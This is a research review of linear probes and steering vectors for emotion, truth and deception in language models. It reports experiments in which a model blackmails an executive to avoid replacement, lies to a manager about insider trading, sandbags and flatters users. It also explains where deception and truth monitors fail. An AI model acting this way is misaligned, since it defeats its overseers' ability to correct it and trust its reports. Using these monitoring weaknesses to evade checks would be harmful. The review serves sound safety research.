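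In the best-known experiment, the model plays an email assistant that learns it will soon be replaced and that the executive in charge of replacing it is having an affair. An early snapshot of Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed the executive in 22% of runs, but the final version was too aware of being tested to do so. Adding the *desperate* vector raised the snapshot's rate to 72% and adding the *calm* vector lowered it to zero, according to *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (Jeong, 2026). Steering strongly away from *calm* often led the model to email the whole company about the affair, which does not count as blackmail.

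These results show that the vectors influence behaviour, but not which of the concepts in a vector is responsible. If the *desperate* vector contains urgency and ruin as well as desperation, steering with it adds all three, and any one of them might make a threatened assistant more likely to take drastic action.

### How far vocabulary alone gets

Banning the emotion word from a story doesn't remove other words associated with the emotion. One of Anthropic's sample stories for *desperate* is about a man who has lost his job and is facing arrest, and whose wife has left him. The word *desperate* never appears in the story, but many of the story's other words often appear near it in other texts.

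Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, tested how well such vocabulary works without a language model. Barenholtz represented each story by the plain average of its static word vectors, which ignores word order, and otherwise used much the same method. Anthropic has not released its stories, so the test used an independent replication in which Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a much smaller model, wrote about 12 emotions under the same prompt. Of 1,300 generated texts, 493 were unusable, nearly all because they named an emotion despite the ban. That left 709 stories and 98 neutral dialogues. Barenholtz computed the directions from three quarters of the topics and tested them on 188 stories about the remaining topics.

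A second set of directions came from the emotion words alone, without stories. Each direction was one word's static vector minus the average of the other eleven, with the same neutral components removed.

| Static vectors | Directions from | AUROC | Right emotion out of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | Stories | 0.838 | 41.5% |
| GloVe | Emotion word | 0.752 | 27.7% |
| word2vec | Stories | 0.873 | 48.4% |
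| word2vec | Emotion word | 0.779 | 33.0% |
| fastText | Stories | 0.876 | 51.1% |
| fastText | Emotion word | 0.802 | 31.4% |
| Guessing | | 0.500 | 8.3% |

The stories help, but the emotion word alone accounts for 75% to 80% of the improvement in AUROC over guessing, and for 54% to 62% of the improvement in accuracy. Barenholtz also used GoEmotions, a set of Reddit comments that people labelled with 27 emotions. Static vectors reached an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.82 on these comments. Removing the roughly one quarter of comments that contained an emotion word or a synonym lowered the AUROC by only about 0.01.

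Sofroniew and colleagues expected that a simple embedding model, applied to the stories or even to the emotion words, might show a similar arrangement of emotions, and they treated that arrangement as a sanity check.

Barenholtz did not run a language model on the same stories, so the table doesn't show how much the extra layers would add. Hollowell (2026) makes that comparison in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, but for the arrangement of the emotions, not accuracy. Hollowell had Sonnet 4.5 write 205,200 new stories from the original prompt and ran them through Gemma-2-27b, a Google model trained only to predict text, not to act as an assistant. One set of vectors came from layer 31 of 46, and another from the model's input embeddings, before any layer had run.

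Most of the arrangement was already in the embeddings. Hollowell computed the cosine similarity between every pair of emotions in each set, and the two tables had a similarity of 0.88. *Afraid* and *scared*, for example, had a cosine of 0.960 in the embeddings and 0.987 at layer 31. The exception was arousal, or how intense or activated an emotion is (*furious* is high, *serene* is low). The second principal component of the vectors correlated with human ratings of arousal at only 0.18 in the embeddings but 0.67 at layer 31, so the model's layers contribute most of the distinction between intense and quiet emotions. The first component's correlation with valence rose less, from 0.48 to 0.72.

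### The same words with a different dose

Barenholtz accepts that a baseline of averaged word vectors cannot explain the steering results or handle texts that differ in meaning but hardly at all in wording. In one of several such tests by Sofroniew and colleagues, a user reports having taken Tylenol for back pain, and only the number of milligrams changes. Activations along the emotion vectors changed as the dose went from safe to dangerous. In a related prompt, where the user feels great and asks for more, early layers showed no systematic difference between 1,000 and 8,000 milligrams, but in late layers the *terrified* vector was more active for the larger dose.

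Negation gave a similar result. When a user reported not feeling an emotion, the vector for that emotion still activated on the emotion word in early layers, but its activation fell to nearly zero in late layers. By contrast, an average of word vectors barely changes when the word *not* is added. In another pair of prompts, the user said that their marriage was going either really well or really badly, then described a big anniversary party in identical words. In late layers, the activation of the happiness vector differed between the two prompts throughout the identical part.

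Compared with accuracy on the stories, these results are better evidence that the model's activations reflect the meaning of a text. They are weaker evidence that the stories were needed to find the directions. A late-layer activation depends on the whole prompt, whichever direction a researcher uses to read it, so its projection onto a direction computed from the word *terrified* alone might also vary with the dose. Testing both directions on the same prompts would show what the 1,200 stories add.

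The replication stories also differ from Anthropic's. A small model wrote them, and they cover 12 emotions instead of 171, with at most one story for each combination of emotion and topic. The small model's vocabulary may be more stereotyped than Claude's, which would make the baseline look better, or its stories may be less clear, which would make the baseline look worse.

### Changing the writer

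Van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, varied who writes the stories. Two small open models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, each wrote nine stories for each of the 171 emotions, and each model then read both sets. The team correlated the first two principal components of the emotion vectors with human ratings of valence and arousal. These are the highest correlations across layers:

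| Reader | Writer | Valence | Arousal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | Apertus-8B | 0.72 | 0.17 |
| Apertus-8B | Gemma-4-E4B | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | Apertus-8B | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | Gemma-4-E4B | 0.83 | 0.41 |

The valence correlation hardly depends on which model wrote the stories, but the arousal correlation is much higher with Gemma's stories, whichever model reads them (0.45 against 0.17, and 0.41 against 0.21). The difference therefore can't come from each model reading its own writing best. Gemma's stories may be more varied and include more physical signs of excitement, but van der Ben and colleagues did not check this.

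They also conclude that the overall space of emotions is the same for both sets of stories and that only the valence axis moves. Their evidence that the space is the same is weak. They compared layers within each set of stories and found similar patterns in the two sets. This shows that the vectors change in similar ways across layers, but not that the two sets of stories produce the same vectors.

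Hollowell's replication used Gemma instead of Sonnet 4.5 to read the stories but kept the same writer, and its results are close to the original. The first principal component explains 26.7% of the variance among the vectors, compared with about 27% in Sonnet 4.5. Its correlation with human valence ratings is 0.72, against 0.81 in the original, and the arousal correlation is 0.67, against 0.66. Hollowell couldn't take cosines between the two sets of vectors, because they belong to different models, but could compare how the emotions group into ten families. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is identical, Gemma's groupings agreed with Anthropic's at 0.66 on average. Repeated runs of the same clustering on Gemma agreed with each other at 0.69, so the two models' groupings match about as closely as the variation between runs allows.

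Hollowell still does not count arousal as replicated, because it appears only in the later layers and only with the full list of words. When Hollowell repeated the analysis with random sets of 27 emotions, the median correlation fell to 0.43. The result therefore depends on how many emotions are on the list, much as conclusions about gender depended on the seed words. The choice of words, rather than Gemma, also explains why 93 of the 171 emotions are on the negative side of the valence axis, since human ratings would put at least as many there.

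The replication also found a possible side effect of the ban on emotion words. Hollowell searched 47,274 documents of ordinary text for the twenty passages that most strongly activate each vector. For sixteen vectors representing kinds of fear, the search returned only 72 different passages out of a possible 320, and Hollowell compares the whole group to a single detector of racing hearts. A writer who can't use *afraid* or *terrified* has to show fear some other way, and a pounding heart is an obvious choice, so the ban may have replaced emotion words with another verbal cue.

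Jeong compared emotion vectors from text a model writes with vectors from text it reads, for 20 emotions in small models. In the writing condition, each model wrote ten stories per emotion, and Jeong took the activation halfway through each. In the reading condition, the model read three prepared passages per emotion, and Jeong took the activation at the last token. The vectors for different emotions were more distinct in the writing condition in all seven comparisons. In SmolLM2, the average cosine similarity between the vectors for two emotions was 0.357 for writing and 0.665 for reading. But the two conditions also differ in the choice of token and the number of texts, and Jeong did not measure whether the writing and reading vectors for the same emotion agree.

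Jeong also found that the vectors for opposites such as *happy* and *sad* always had a positive cosine similarity, and took this as a sign that Anthropic's method does not transfer directly to small models. A more likely explanation is that the two methods subtract different averages. Jeong subtracted the average of neutral texts, so every vector keeps whatever emotional texts have in common. Anthropic subtracted the average of all the emotions, which removes the common part and forces the average dot product between different emotions to be negative.

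### Whose emotion the label describes

An emotion label on a story usually describes how its one main character feels, but in a conversation it could describe either person. Sofroniew and colleagues had a model write dialogues in which each speaker had an assigned emotion, then computed one set of vectors for the current speaker's emotion and another for the other person's. The two vectors for the same emotion were nearly perpendicular, and the vectors from the stories were closer to those for the current speaker. Yet the emotions were arranged in almost the same way within each set, with *afraid* near *nervous* and far from *happy*, so a researcher who looked only at that arrangement would think the two sets represented the same thing.

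The team also tried to find the emotion a character has throughout a dialogue, whether or not it shows. They wrote dialogues in which the character expresses the emotion, hides it, talks about something neutral, writes a story or discusses other people. A logistic regression probe trained on all of these picked the right emotion out of 15 in 39% to 83% of held-out cases, depending on the kind of dialogue, compared with 6.7% for guessing. On ordinary documents it responded only weakly, and the passages it ranked highest had little emotional content. The probe had probably learned quirks of the training dialogues, which the held-out test could not detect because its cases came from the same generator.

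### Labelled comments and pictures

Using text written and labelled by people avoids patterns peculiar to model-written stories. In *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026) applied the same method to 7,417 GoEmotions comments, each with exactly one of eight emotion labels, in two small Qwen2.5 models. They used the resulting eight scores to classify tweets as positive or negative, with 88.7% and 90.7% accuracy. Removing the emotion directions from the activations reduced the models' own accuracy on tweets by 2.4 and 1.1 percentage points more than removing random directions with an equally large effect on the activations. For film reviews, the corresponding losses were about 0.6 points and not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

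The scores therefore contain a lot of information about sentiment, but the models seem to use only a little of it. Four of the eight emotions are positive and four are negative, so we would expect the scores to predict sentiment to some extent. That success doesn't show whether Reddit comments and stories define the same concept of fear or joy.

An emotion can also be defined by pictures, which are very different from a word list. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (Xing, Liu and colleagues, 2026) computed vectors for six emotions in three models that process both text and images. The vectors came from seven sources: stories by three different writer models, two collections of photographed faces, artificial portraits, and artificial scenes meant to evoke an emotion. In the same model, the text vector and the image vector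 for an emotion had a cosine of only 0.15 to 0.31.

Changing the source also changed the similarities between emotions more than changing the model did. Xing and colleagues compared tables of these similarities, using a score where 1 means the same pattern. The median score was 0.95 for two models with the same source, and 0.66 for two sources in the same model. Much of the largest change came from RAF-DB, one of the two collections of faces. Its vectors put disgust closer to happiness and fear closer to anger than the other sources did. Both collections have labels for the same six emotions, so the difference presumably comes from which faces they contain and how people labelled them.

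Despite the low cosines between them, the text and image vectors are arranged somewhat similarly. Xing and colleagues found the rotation that best matches the text vectors of five emotions to their image vectors, then applied it to the text vector of the sixth. For every image source except RAF-DB, the rotated vector had a cosine of 0.29 to 0.53 with the sixth emotion's actual image vector, more than chance would explain in all 27 comparisons. For RAF-DB the range was 0.08 to 0.21, and only four of nine comparisons passed the same test.

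Emotion vectors computed from stories and from faces also had similar steering effects on Qwen3-VL, even though they are more than 70 degrees apart. When Xing and colleagues added a face vector while the model was processing an image of a face, the log-probability of that emotion rose by about 5, which multiplies its probability by more than 100, and the other emotions became less likely. Random directions had almost no effect. The story vectors may have had similar effects partly because the steering was so strong. The added vector was half as long as a typical activation, so with a cosine of 0.25, the part of a story vector that lies along the face vector is still an eighth as long as a typical activation. Relative to each model's activations, that is more than the strongest steering in the blackmail experiment. Similar effects under strong steering are therefore poor evidence that two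 definitions give the same direction.

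## Truth defined by datasets of true and false statements

Truth is a natural concept to define with a labelled dataset because true and false sentences can use the same words, unlike stories about fear and stories about joy. For example, "The city of Paris is in France" is true and "The city of Lima is in France" is false, but Paris also appears in false sentences and Lima in true ones. Researchers can label each sentence by checking the facts, and they can combine cities and countries so that no single word reveals the label.

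In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) used templates to build datasets of true and false statements about the locations of cities, the meanings of Spanish words and the sizes of numbers. They also made negated copies with "not". In Llama-2 models, they read the activation at the end of each sentence, because copying it from a true statement into a false one changed whether the model classified the statement as true. In the two larger models, probes trained on number comparisons classified the Spanish translations with more than 95% accuracy, although the two datasets have different topics and templates. They also steered the 13-billion-parameter model by adding the difference between the mean activations of true and false statements, computed from city statements and their negations. This closed 85% of the gap between the model's confidence that false translations were true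 and its confidence that true ones were. The logistic regression direction from the same data closed only 33% of the gap.

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, offer one explanation for why a model trained to predict text would have such a direction. If true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false statements near other false ones, a model can better predict the next word by tracking whether the surrounding text is true or false. They trained a one-layer model on artificial text with this property. The model first memorized the individual facts and only much later learned to separate true statements from false ones along a line.

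### Negated statements

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) raised an early objection to truth probes. They trained small neural networks on LLaMA-30B activations, using an existing set of labelled statements about animals, companies and other topics. On scientific facts, a topic left out of training, the probes were 81% to 83% accurate, depending on the layer. On negated facts such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to between 37% and 41%, which is worse than guessing. Adding the original scientific facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated facts to only 53% to 60%. They concluded that the probes were probably detecting some other property that correlates with truth in the training data.

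Marks and Tegmark suggest that a probe trained on true and false statements may also pick up close association, as between Paris and France. Among plain city statements, the true ones pair associated names and the false ones do not, so association has a weight of 1 in the difference of means, just as truth does. Among negated statements the pattern reverses, since "The city of Paris is not in France" is false, and association has a weight of −1. In a dataset with equal numbers of both, association cancels and truth keeps its weight of 1. As this predicts, adding negated city statements to the training data improved transfer, mainly to other negated statements. The probability of the text behaves like association, in that its correlation with truth in Llama-2-70B was 0.85 for the city statements and −0.63 for their negations.

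Whether a probe transfers to negated statements also depends on the layer. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained a probe on plain city statements at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B. From layer 4 on, the probes were nearly perfect on statements of the same kind. On negated statements, the probes from the middle layers did well, but those from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC close to 0, which means they scored false statements above true ones almost every time. A researcher who tested only one layer could therefore conclude that the model has a general truth direction or that it has none, depending on the layer. The choice of layer can't fully explain the earlier failure, because Levinstein and Herrmann used three of the last nine layers of their model. Their model was older, though, and their statements were less uniform.

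### How much the wording gives away

Even a dataset built from templates can leak its labels. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, measures the leak with a floor, the accuracy that simple classifiers reach from the text alone, without a language model. Here they see only which short runs of words and letters a statement contains. The ceiling is the best accuracy possible from the full input, which Garg sets to 1 for truth, and the gap between floor and ceiling is the headroom. The share of the headroom that a probe recovers is

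(probe accuracy − floor) / (1 − floor)

The floor is near chance for most of Marks and Tegmark's datasets, for example 0.46 for cities, but it is 0.99 and 0.97 for the two sets of number comparisons. A statement that ends in "larger than ninety-eight" is almost always false, so a classifier can do well by learning which numbers usually appear in which place. A high probe score within those two sets therefore provides very little evidence about the model.

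Transfer is a better test, because wording cues from one dataset are usually useless in another. Garg trained the text classifiers on one dataset, tested them on another, and compared them with the accuracies that Marks and Tegmark had published for two sizes of Llama-2:

| Training data | Test data | Floor | Probe, 13B | Probe, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger-than and smaller-than | Translations | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
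| Cities and negated cities | Negated translations | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Cities | Negated cities | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.37 |
| Larger-than | Smaller-than | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.55 |

In the first row, the probes achieve (0.97 − 0.49) / (1 − 0.49) = 94% of the possible improvement over 0.49. The second row is stronger evidence for a truth direction. Wording doesn't help predict which of its statements are true, and a probe that detected close association between words would score far below chance, because a negated translation is false when its words are closely associated.

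In the last two rows, the cues reverse. A number that makes "larger than" false makes "smaller than" true, so the text classifier gets every statement wrong, and the smaller model's probe does almost as badly. Garg does not compute a share of headroom for these rows. The larger model's probe does better than the smaller one's on number comparisons and much worse on negated cities, so using a larger model does not reliably fix the problem.

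The floors depend on how strong the classifiers used to set them are, and Garg notes that better classifiers could raise them. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) guards against a related leak by training probes on a model's own answers with four balanced classes of labels, chosen so that features of the answer alone carry no information about the target.

### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lying

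The template datasets cover only simple facts about the world. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, asked whether other kinds of truth have the same direction. They assembled true and false examples of five kinds:

| Kind of truth | Example of a true statement |
|---|---|
| Definitional | A triangle has three sides |
| Empirical | Water boils at 100°C at sea level |
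| Logical | If *a* = *b* and *b* = *c*, then *a* equals *c* |
| Fictional | Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor |
| Ethical | Telling the jury the correct information is not wrong |

For the first four kinds, the language model Gemini-3-Pro wrote true claims and turned them into false ones by adding "not", changing a quantity or substituting wrong information. This gave about 1,200 statements of each kind, each presented as the model's reply to a user who asks for a fact. The ethical examples come from an existing dataset. The variety of false statements should make shortcuts harder, but "not" is presumably still more common in the false statements than in the true ones. Garg did not compute floors for these datasets.

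The sixth dataset contains sycophantic lies, in which a model changes its answer to please the user. The researchers asked Llama-3.3-70B multiple-choice questions in science and mathematics and recorded its answers. They then asked again, adding a short biography of an expert user who states a preferred answer. The response counts as a lie if the model abandons its original answer for the user's. In the matching honest case, the user prefers the answer that the model gave originally. The model agrees with the user in both cases, so agreement alone does not distinguish lies from honest answers.

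Some of these may not be lies. A physics professor's opinion is evidence about physics, so a model might change its answer because that opinion persuaded it. The model changed its answer less often when it was more confident in its first one, as we would expect if it were weighing evidence. Ying and colleagues got similar results when they kept only confident answers or only correct ones, which makes persuasion less likely but doesn't rule it out.

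In the seventh dataset, which Ying and colleagues call expectation-inverted, ordinary true and false statements follow the instruction "Pretend you're a dishonest person making statements about the world". The user now expects falsehoods, and the researchers count a true statement as the lie because it violates that expectation.

Within each dataset, a linear probe had an AUROC above 0.95. Probes trained on any of the five kinds of truth also worked well on the other four, though this result was helped somewhat because the researchers had chosen the layer and the estimator for good transfer among these five. On sycophantic and expectation-inverted lying, the same probes were close to chance, at about 0.55. A probe trained on the expectation-inverted set had an AUROC of about 0.28 on the five kinds of truth, which means it usually ranked true and false statements in the wrong order. A single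 probe trained on all the datasets together did about as well on each as the best individual probe.

### Truth against instructions

The labels explain much of the reversal. In the expectation-inverted set, true statements have the label "lie", so a probe trained there learns to classify true statements as lies. It scores 0.28 against the ordinary labels, but would have scored 0.72 if it had been trained with them. The probe therefore found something related to plain truth, but with the labels reversed.

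The near-chance result in the other direction also has a plausible explanation. When a user asks for a fact, a true statement is also what the user asked for, so a probe trained on such examples gives weight both to truth and to matching the request. After the instruction to be dishonest, a true statement no longer matches the request, and the two effects on the probe may roughly cancel.

Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, give evidence that truth probes do respond to whether a reply follows instructions. They trained a probe on Marks and Tegmark's city and translation statements, including the negated ones, in the same Llama-3.3-70B. They then tested it on simple questions with a formatting instruction, where the correct answer had the wrong kind of brackets and the wrong answer had the right kind. The AUROC for correctness was 0.105, meaning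 the probe scored wrong answers above correct ones in about 90% of pairs. A version trained on bare statements, without any user or request, had an AUROC of 0.070, so requests in the training data can't be the only cause. Perhaps the model represents truth and instruction-following along overlapping directions.

To fix this, the team added questions that the model was told to answer incorrectly, with labels that still followed the facts. They also added a third topic, chemical element symbols. The new probe scored 1.000 on the brackets test, as it should, since the team had designed the data to separate truth from compliance. It also improved on a test less like its training data. In that test, the model plays characters such as a flat-earther, and the probe has to rank correct answers above the character's answers. When both kinds of answer followed the same character prompt, the AUROC rose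 from 0.885 to 0.976.

Ying and colleagues and von Klinski and colleagues gave opposite labels to very similar situations. When a false statement follows an instruction to say false things, Ying and colleagues label it honest and von Klinski and colleagues label it false. Both groups trained a linear probe on the same model, and each probe did well on all of its own group's datasets. The model's activations contain enough information for either definition, and the labels determine which one the probe follows. Simple facts alone can't show which definition a probe follows, because both definitions give them the same labels.

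### A cosine weighted by the data

Ying and colleagues also asked why some probes transfer and others do not. The plain cosine similarity between two probes was not much help. Definitional probes separated true from false empirical statements with an AUROC of 0.99, even though the plain cosine similarities between most of the probes were near zero. The researchers replaced it with the Mahalanobis cosine similarity, which takes the test data into account. For probe directions *a* and *b* it is

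cos_Σ(*a*, *b*) = *a*ᵀΣ*b* / (√(*a*ᵀΣ*a*) √(*b*ᵀΣ*b*))

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations, which records how much each dimension varies and which dimensions vary together. If all dimensions varied equally and independently, this would be the plain cosine.

Suppose the data have two independent dimensions, with variances of 100 and 1, and the probes are *a* = (1, 3) and *b* = (1, −3). The plain cosine is (1 − 9)/10 = −0.8, so the probes seem to point in nearly opposite directions. The weighted cosine is (100 − 9)/(100 + 9) = 0.83. The probes' weights on the second dimension have opposite signs, but the data hardly vary along it, so both probes give most examples similar scores. The weighted cosine equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data.

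In the real activations, most of the variation lies in fewer than 200 of 8,192 dimensions. A probe's weights on the remaining dimensions have little effect on its scores, but they count fully in the plain cosine. For each pair of datasets, Ying and colleagues therefore calculated the cosine between the two probes weighted by the covariance of the second dataset. This weighted cosine accounted for 98% of the variance in transfer AUROC, and the plain cosine for 56%. In simulations with five kinds of artificial data, the weighted cosine always accounted for at least 95%, and the plain cosine for between 1% and 55%.

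*Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte, 2026) later proved why the relationship is so close. When the classes are balanced and the scores follow normal distributions, both the AUROC and the weighted cosine are S-shaped functions of the distance between the class averages, relative to the spread of scores within each class. In the simplest case, where the reference probe is nearly perfect, a probe whose class averages are one standard deviation apart has a weighted cosine of 0.45 and an AUROC of 0.76. At two standard deviations, the values are 0.71 and 0.92.

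The weighted cosine therefore explains transfer well but is not very useful for predicting it, because it requires a probe trained on the test dataset, and anyone with the labels to train that probe could measure transfer directly. It is more useful as a warning against relying on plain cosines. For example, the emotion vectors from stories and from faces had low plain cosines but might still rank many inputs in a similar order.

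### Shared and separate directions

It is tempting to conclude from poor transfer that a model has no shared truth direction, and from good transfer that the probe has found one. Neither conclusion follows. Let *t* be +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and suppose that two features, with perpendicular vectors, behave differently in two datasets:

| First feature | Second feature | Trained on | Result |
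|---|---|---|---|
| *t* in both datasets | *t* in dataset 1, −*t* in dataset 2 | Dataset 1 | The score in dataset 2 is *t* − *t* = 0 |
| *t* in both datasets | *t* in dataset 1, 0 in dataset 2 | Dataset 1 | The score in dataset 2 is *t* |
| *t* in dataset 1, 0 in dataset 2 | 0 in dataset 1, *t* in dataset 2 | Both datasets | The score is proportional to *t* in each |

In the top row the probe fails to transfer, even though the first feature works perfectly in both datasets. City statements and their negations are roughly like this. In the middle row the probe transfers perfectly, even though half of it is specific to the first dataset. Ying and colleagues make both points. The bottom row is a problem for their argument, because they take the success of joint training as confirmation that general truth directions exist, and here the direction that works everywhere is only the sum of two unrelated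 features. They acknowledge this possibility when they discuss steering. For the five kinds of truth, transfer between separately trained probes is better evidence than joint training that something is shared.

The researchers looked for both kinds of direction with a two-stage procedure called Stratified INLP (iterative nullspace projection). In the first stage, they trained a probe on all the datasets and removed its direction from every activation. They repeated this with new probes on what remained until they had five perpendicular directions. The first direction classified every dataset with an accuracy of at least 85%. They then removed directions shared by smaller groups of datasets in the same way. In the second stage, they trained a separate probe on each dataset using what was left. Most of these probes were still accurate on their own dataset but close to chance on the others.

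Ying and colleagues also used another erasure method, LEACE, to remove everything that a linear probe could use to recognize one kind of truth, and then retrained the probes. The retrained probes still did almost perfectly on their own kinds of truth. They transferred well to some other kinds but failed on the rest, and which kinds they failed on depended on which kind had been erased. The kinds of truth therefore seem to share several directions in overlapping groups. Ying and colleagues describe the result as a spectrum from fully general to fully specific.

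A direction specific to one dataset could represent a specific kind of truth or a quirk of that dataset, such as the way Gemini makes definitions false. Either would help separate true statements from false ones within that dataset and nowhere else.

Steering gives some evidence that the dataset-specific directions are more than quirks. The researchers steered Llama-3.1-8B along directions from both stages on 1,024 factual questions, each with a correct answer and a wrong answer of the same type, such as two people's names. Steering along the dataset-specific directions raised log P(correct) − log P(wrong) by 0.05 on average, and steering along the general direction lowered it by 0.07. These effects are small. A rise of 0.05 makes the correct answer about 5% more likely relative to the wrong one, and steering rarely changed which of the two was more likely.

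The test also favours the specific directions, because most of them came from datasets of facts and the questions were about facts, whereas the general direction also had to cover sycophancy. The sycophancy-specific direction did even worse than the general one. So the experiment supports steering with a direction from a closely matching dataset, but it doesn't rule out that general truth directions influence what a model says.

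### Sycophancy in base and chat models

A base model has only learned to predict text. Post-training turns it into a chat assistant and often makes it more sycophantic. Ying and colleagues compared the two versions by training probes on definitional, empirical, logical and fictional truth and testing them on sycophantic lies. The AUROC was 0.74 for the base versions of both the 70-billion and 8-billion-parameter Llama models, but fell to 0.62 and 0.59, respectively, for the chat versions. The direction for sycophantic lying was also less similar to the directions for the other kinds of truth in the chat versions.

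The researchers suggest that post-training moves a model's representation of sycophantic lying away from its representations of other falsehoods, and that this may help explain why chat models flatter their users. Results from the Llama models reasonably support the first claim, but in two pairs of Qwen models the same difference appeared only when the researchers regularized the probes more strongly, which limits how large their weights can become. The second claim is speculative, since no experiment changed these representations to see whether sycophancy would follow. Anyone building a monitor may need to retrain a truth probe that looks adequate on a base model before using it on the assistant made from that model. Even in the base models, the probe was a weak detector of sycophancy.

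### Correct answers and answers the model accepts

In all the datasets of simple facts, the true statements are also the ones that a capable model accepts as true. In *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, Lu (2026) separated the two properties by looking for cases where they differ. Four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters answered each question eight times, on either mathematics or film actors. Lu kept questions with both correct and incorrect answers, picked one of each, and asked the model in a separate turn whether it believed the answer was correct, counting only confident verdicts. Lu took the activations from the last token of the answer, before the request for a verdict.

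Correct answers that the model rejects and wrong answers that it endorses can distinguish a direction for correctness from one for the model's own judgement. A direction for correctness should rank the rejected correct answers higher, and a direction for the model's judgement should rank the endorsed wrong answers higher. Lu took the ordinary difference of means between correct and incorrect answers in one subject and tested it on these cases in the other subject. In all eight combinations of model and subject, it ranked the endorsed wrong answers higher, with an AUROC of 0.57 to 0.87 for that order, so the direction followed the model's judgement even though the labels recorded only correctness.

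Lu then tried to separate the two directions. To find the correctness direction, Lu compared correct with incorrect answers among those the model endorsed, did the same among those it rejected, and averaged the two differences. To find the self-judgement direction, Lu compared endorsed with rejected answers in the same way, within the correct answers and within the incorrect ones. Across subjects, the self-judgement direction predicted the model's verdicts with an AUROC of 0.572 to 0.928. The correctness direction predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.167 to 0.441, below chance in every case. The gap remained after Lu controlled for the length and probability of the answers.

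The scores below chance suggest that the correctness direction still contains some self-judgement. A yes-or-no verdict doesn't record how confident the model is, so if a model is surer of the correct answers it endorses than of the wrong ones it endorses, the comparison within endorsed answers will include that difference in confidence. It is also unclear what a correctness direction could have found in these cases, because when a model confidently rejects a correct answer, its activations may contain nothing to show that the answer is right.

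A probe that follows the model's judgement is closer to what a lie detector needs than one that follows the facts, because a lie depends on what the speaker believes. Such a probe would be poor at detecting honest mistakes, since it would pass false statements that the model confidently judges to be true. A user who wants to catch false answers therefore needs a different probe from a safety team that wants to catch lies, even though both might start from the same dataset of true and false statements. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge a similar limit, that their uncontroversial statements cannot separate truth from what people commonly believe.

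## Deception defined by honest and deceptive instructions

Deception involves an intention to mislead, which a direction for falsehood, or even for what a model believes, does not capture. A person can intend to deceive before speaking, and ideally a monitor would detect a model's intention before it answers. One common approach is to tell the model to be honest or dishonest, keep the rest of the text the same, and compare its activations.

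### The same fact after two instructions

Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, built their main probe from pairs of prompts that Zou and colleagues designed in 2023. In each pair, the user tells the model to pretend to be either an honest or a dishonest person making statements about the world. The researchers write the same true fact as the model's reply to both prompts, for example that the blue whale is the largest animal on earth. They run both texts through Llama-3.3-70B and record the activations at layer 22 of 80 for every token in the fact except the last five. In the whale example, this leaves little more than "The blue whale is the", which could begin either a true or a false statement. They then train a logistic regression to predict from a single token's activation which instruction the model received. To score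 a new reply, they average the probe's output over the reply's tokens.

Both classes contain the same facts, so the subject, wording and truth of the statements are identical and falsehood is not part of the definition. The classes differ only in the instruction and its effects on the model as it processes the fact. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues want the main effect to be an intention to finish the sentence deceptively.

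The probe could also be detecting other differences between the two conditions. After the deceptive instruction, the model has just read the word "dishonest" and is playing a dishonest character. Its activations may also reflect that the reply breaks the instruction, because a true fact suits an honest person but not a dishonest one. Leaving out the last five tokens reduces this last difference, but some facts are probably recognisable as true before then. The training data also contains no actual deception, since the model did not write the facts and they are all true. Ying and colleagues used much the same instruction in their expectation-inverted test but labelled the replies by their truth, whereas here every reply that follows the deceptive instruction is labelled deceptive.

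### Insider trading and sandbagging

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested the probe on replies that Llama wrote itself. In the role-play scenarios, it played characters with a reason to lie. In the insider trading scenario, it managed investments under pressure to make a profit and received an illegal tip about a merger. It traded on the tip in 25% of runs and then had to report the trade to its manager. If its report hid the tip or was vague about it, the manager asked directly, and the model nearly always denied knowing. In the sandbagging scenario, its instructions were to answer questions about dangerous science incorrectly and all other questions correctly.

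| Scenario | Honest replies | Deceptive replies | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 84 | 203 | 0.964 |
| Insider trading, report | 669 | 336 | 0.999 |
| Insider trading, follow-up question | 24 | 630 | 0.974 |
| Sandbagging | 511 | 420 | 0.983 |

The insider trading results are the most impressive, because nobody told the model to lie in that scenario. The probe's training data contained only simple facts and an instruction to pretend, yet the probe almost perfectly separated reports that hid the tip from reports that admitted it. But the deception in all these scenarios is easy to see. GPT-4o did about as well as the probe by reading the transcripts, so the scores do not show that the probe could catch a lie a careful reader would miss. GPT-4o also supplied most of the labels, and the researchers left out replies it judged ambiguous.

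Most replies that a monitor checks would have nothing to do with deception, so the team set the threshold to flag 1% of Llama's replies to ordinary requests. The probe then caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive replies, but it also flagged many honest replies in the same scenarios. In one case, an employee who had exaggerated their role in a project admitted it to their manager, and the probe scored the confession as more deceptive than practically all of the ordinary replies. Apollo Research, where the team worked, says the probe may partly detect text related to deception, not only deceptive text. On both insider trading tests, the catch rate fell to almost zero when the team used a layer two steps later, although the probe there still separated honest from deceptive replies fairly well.

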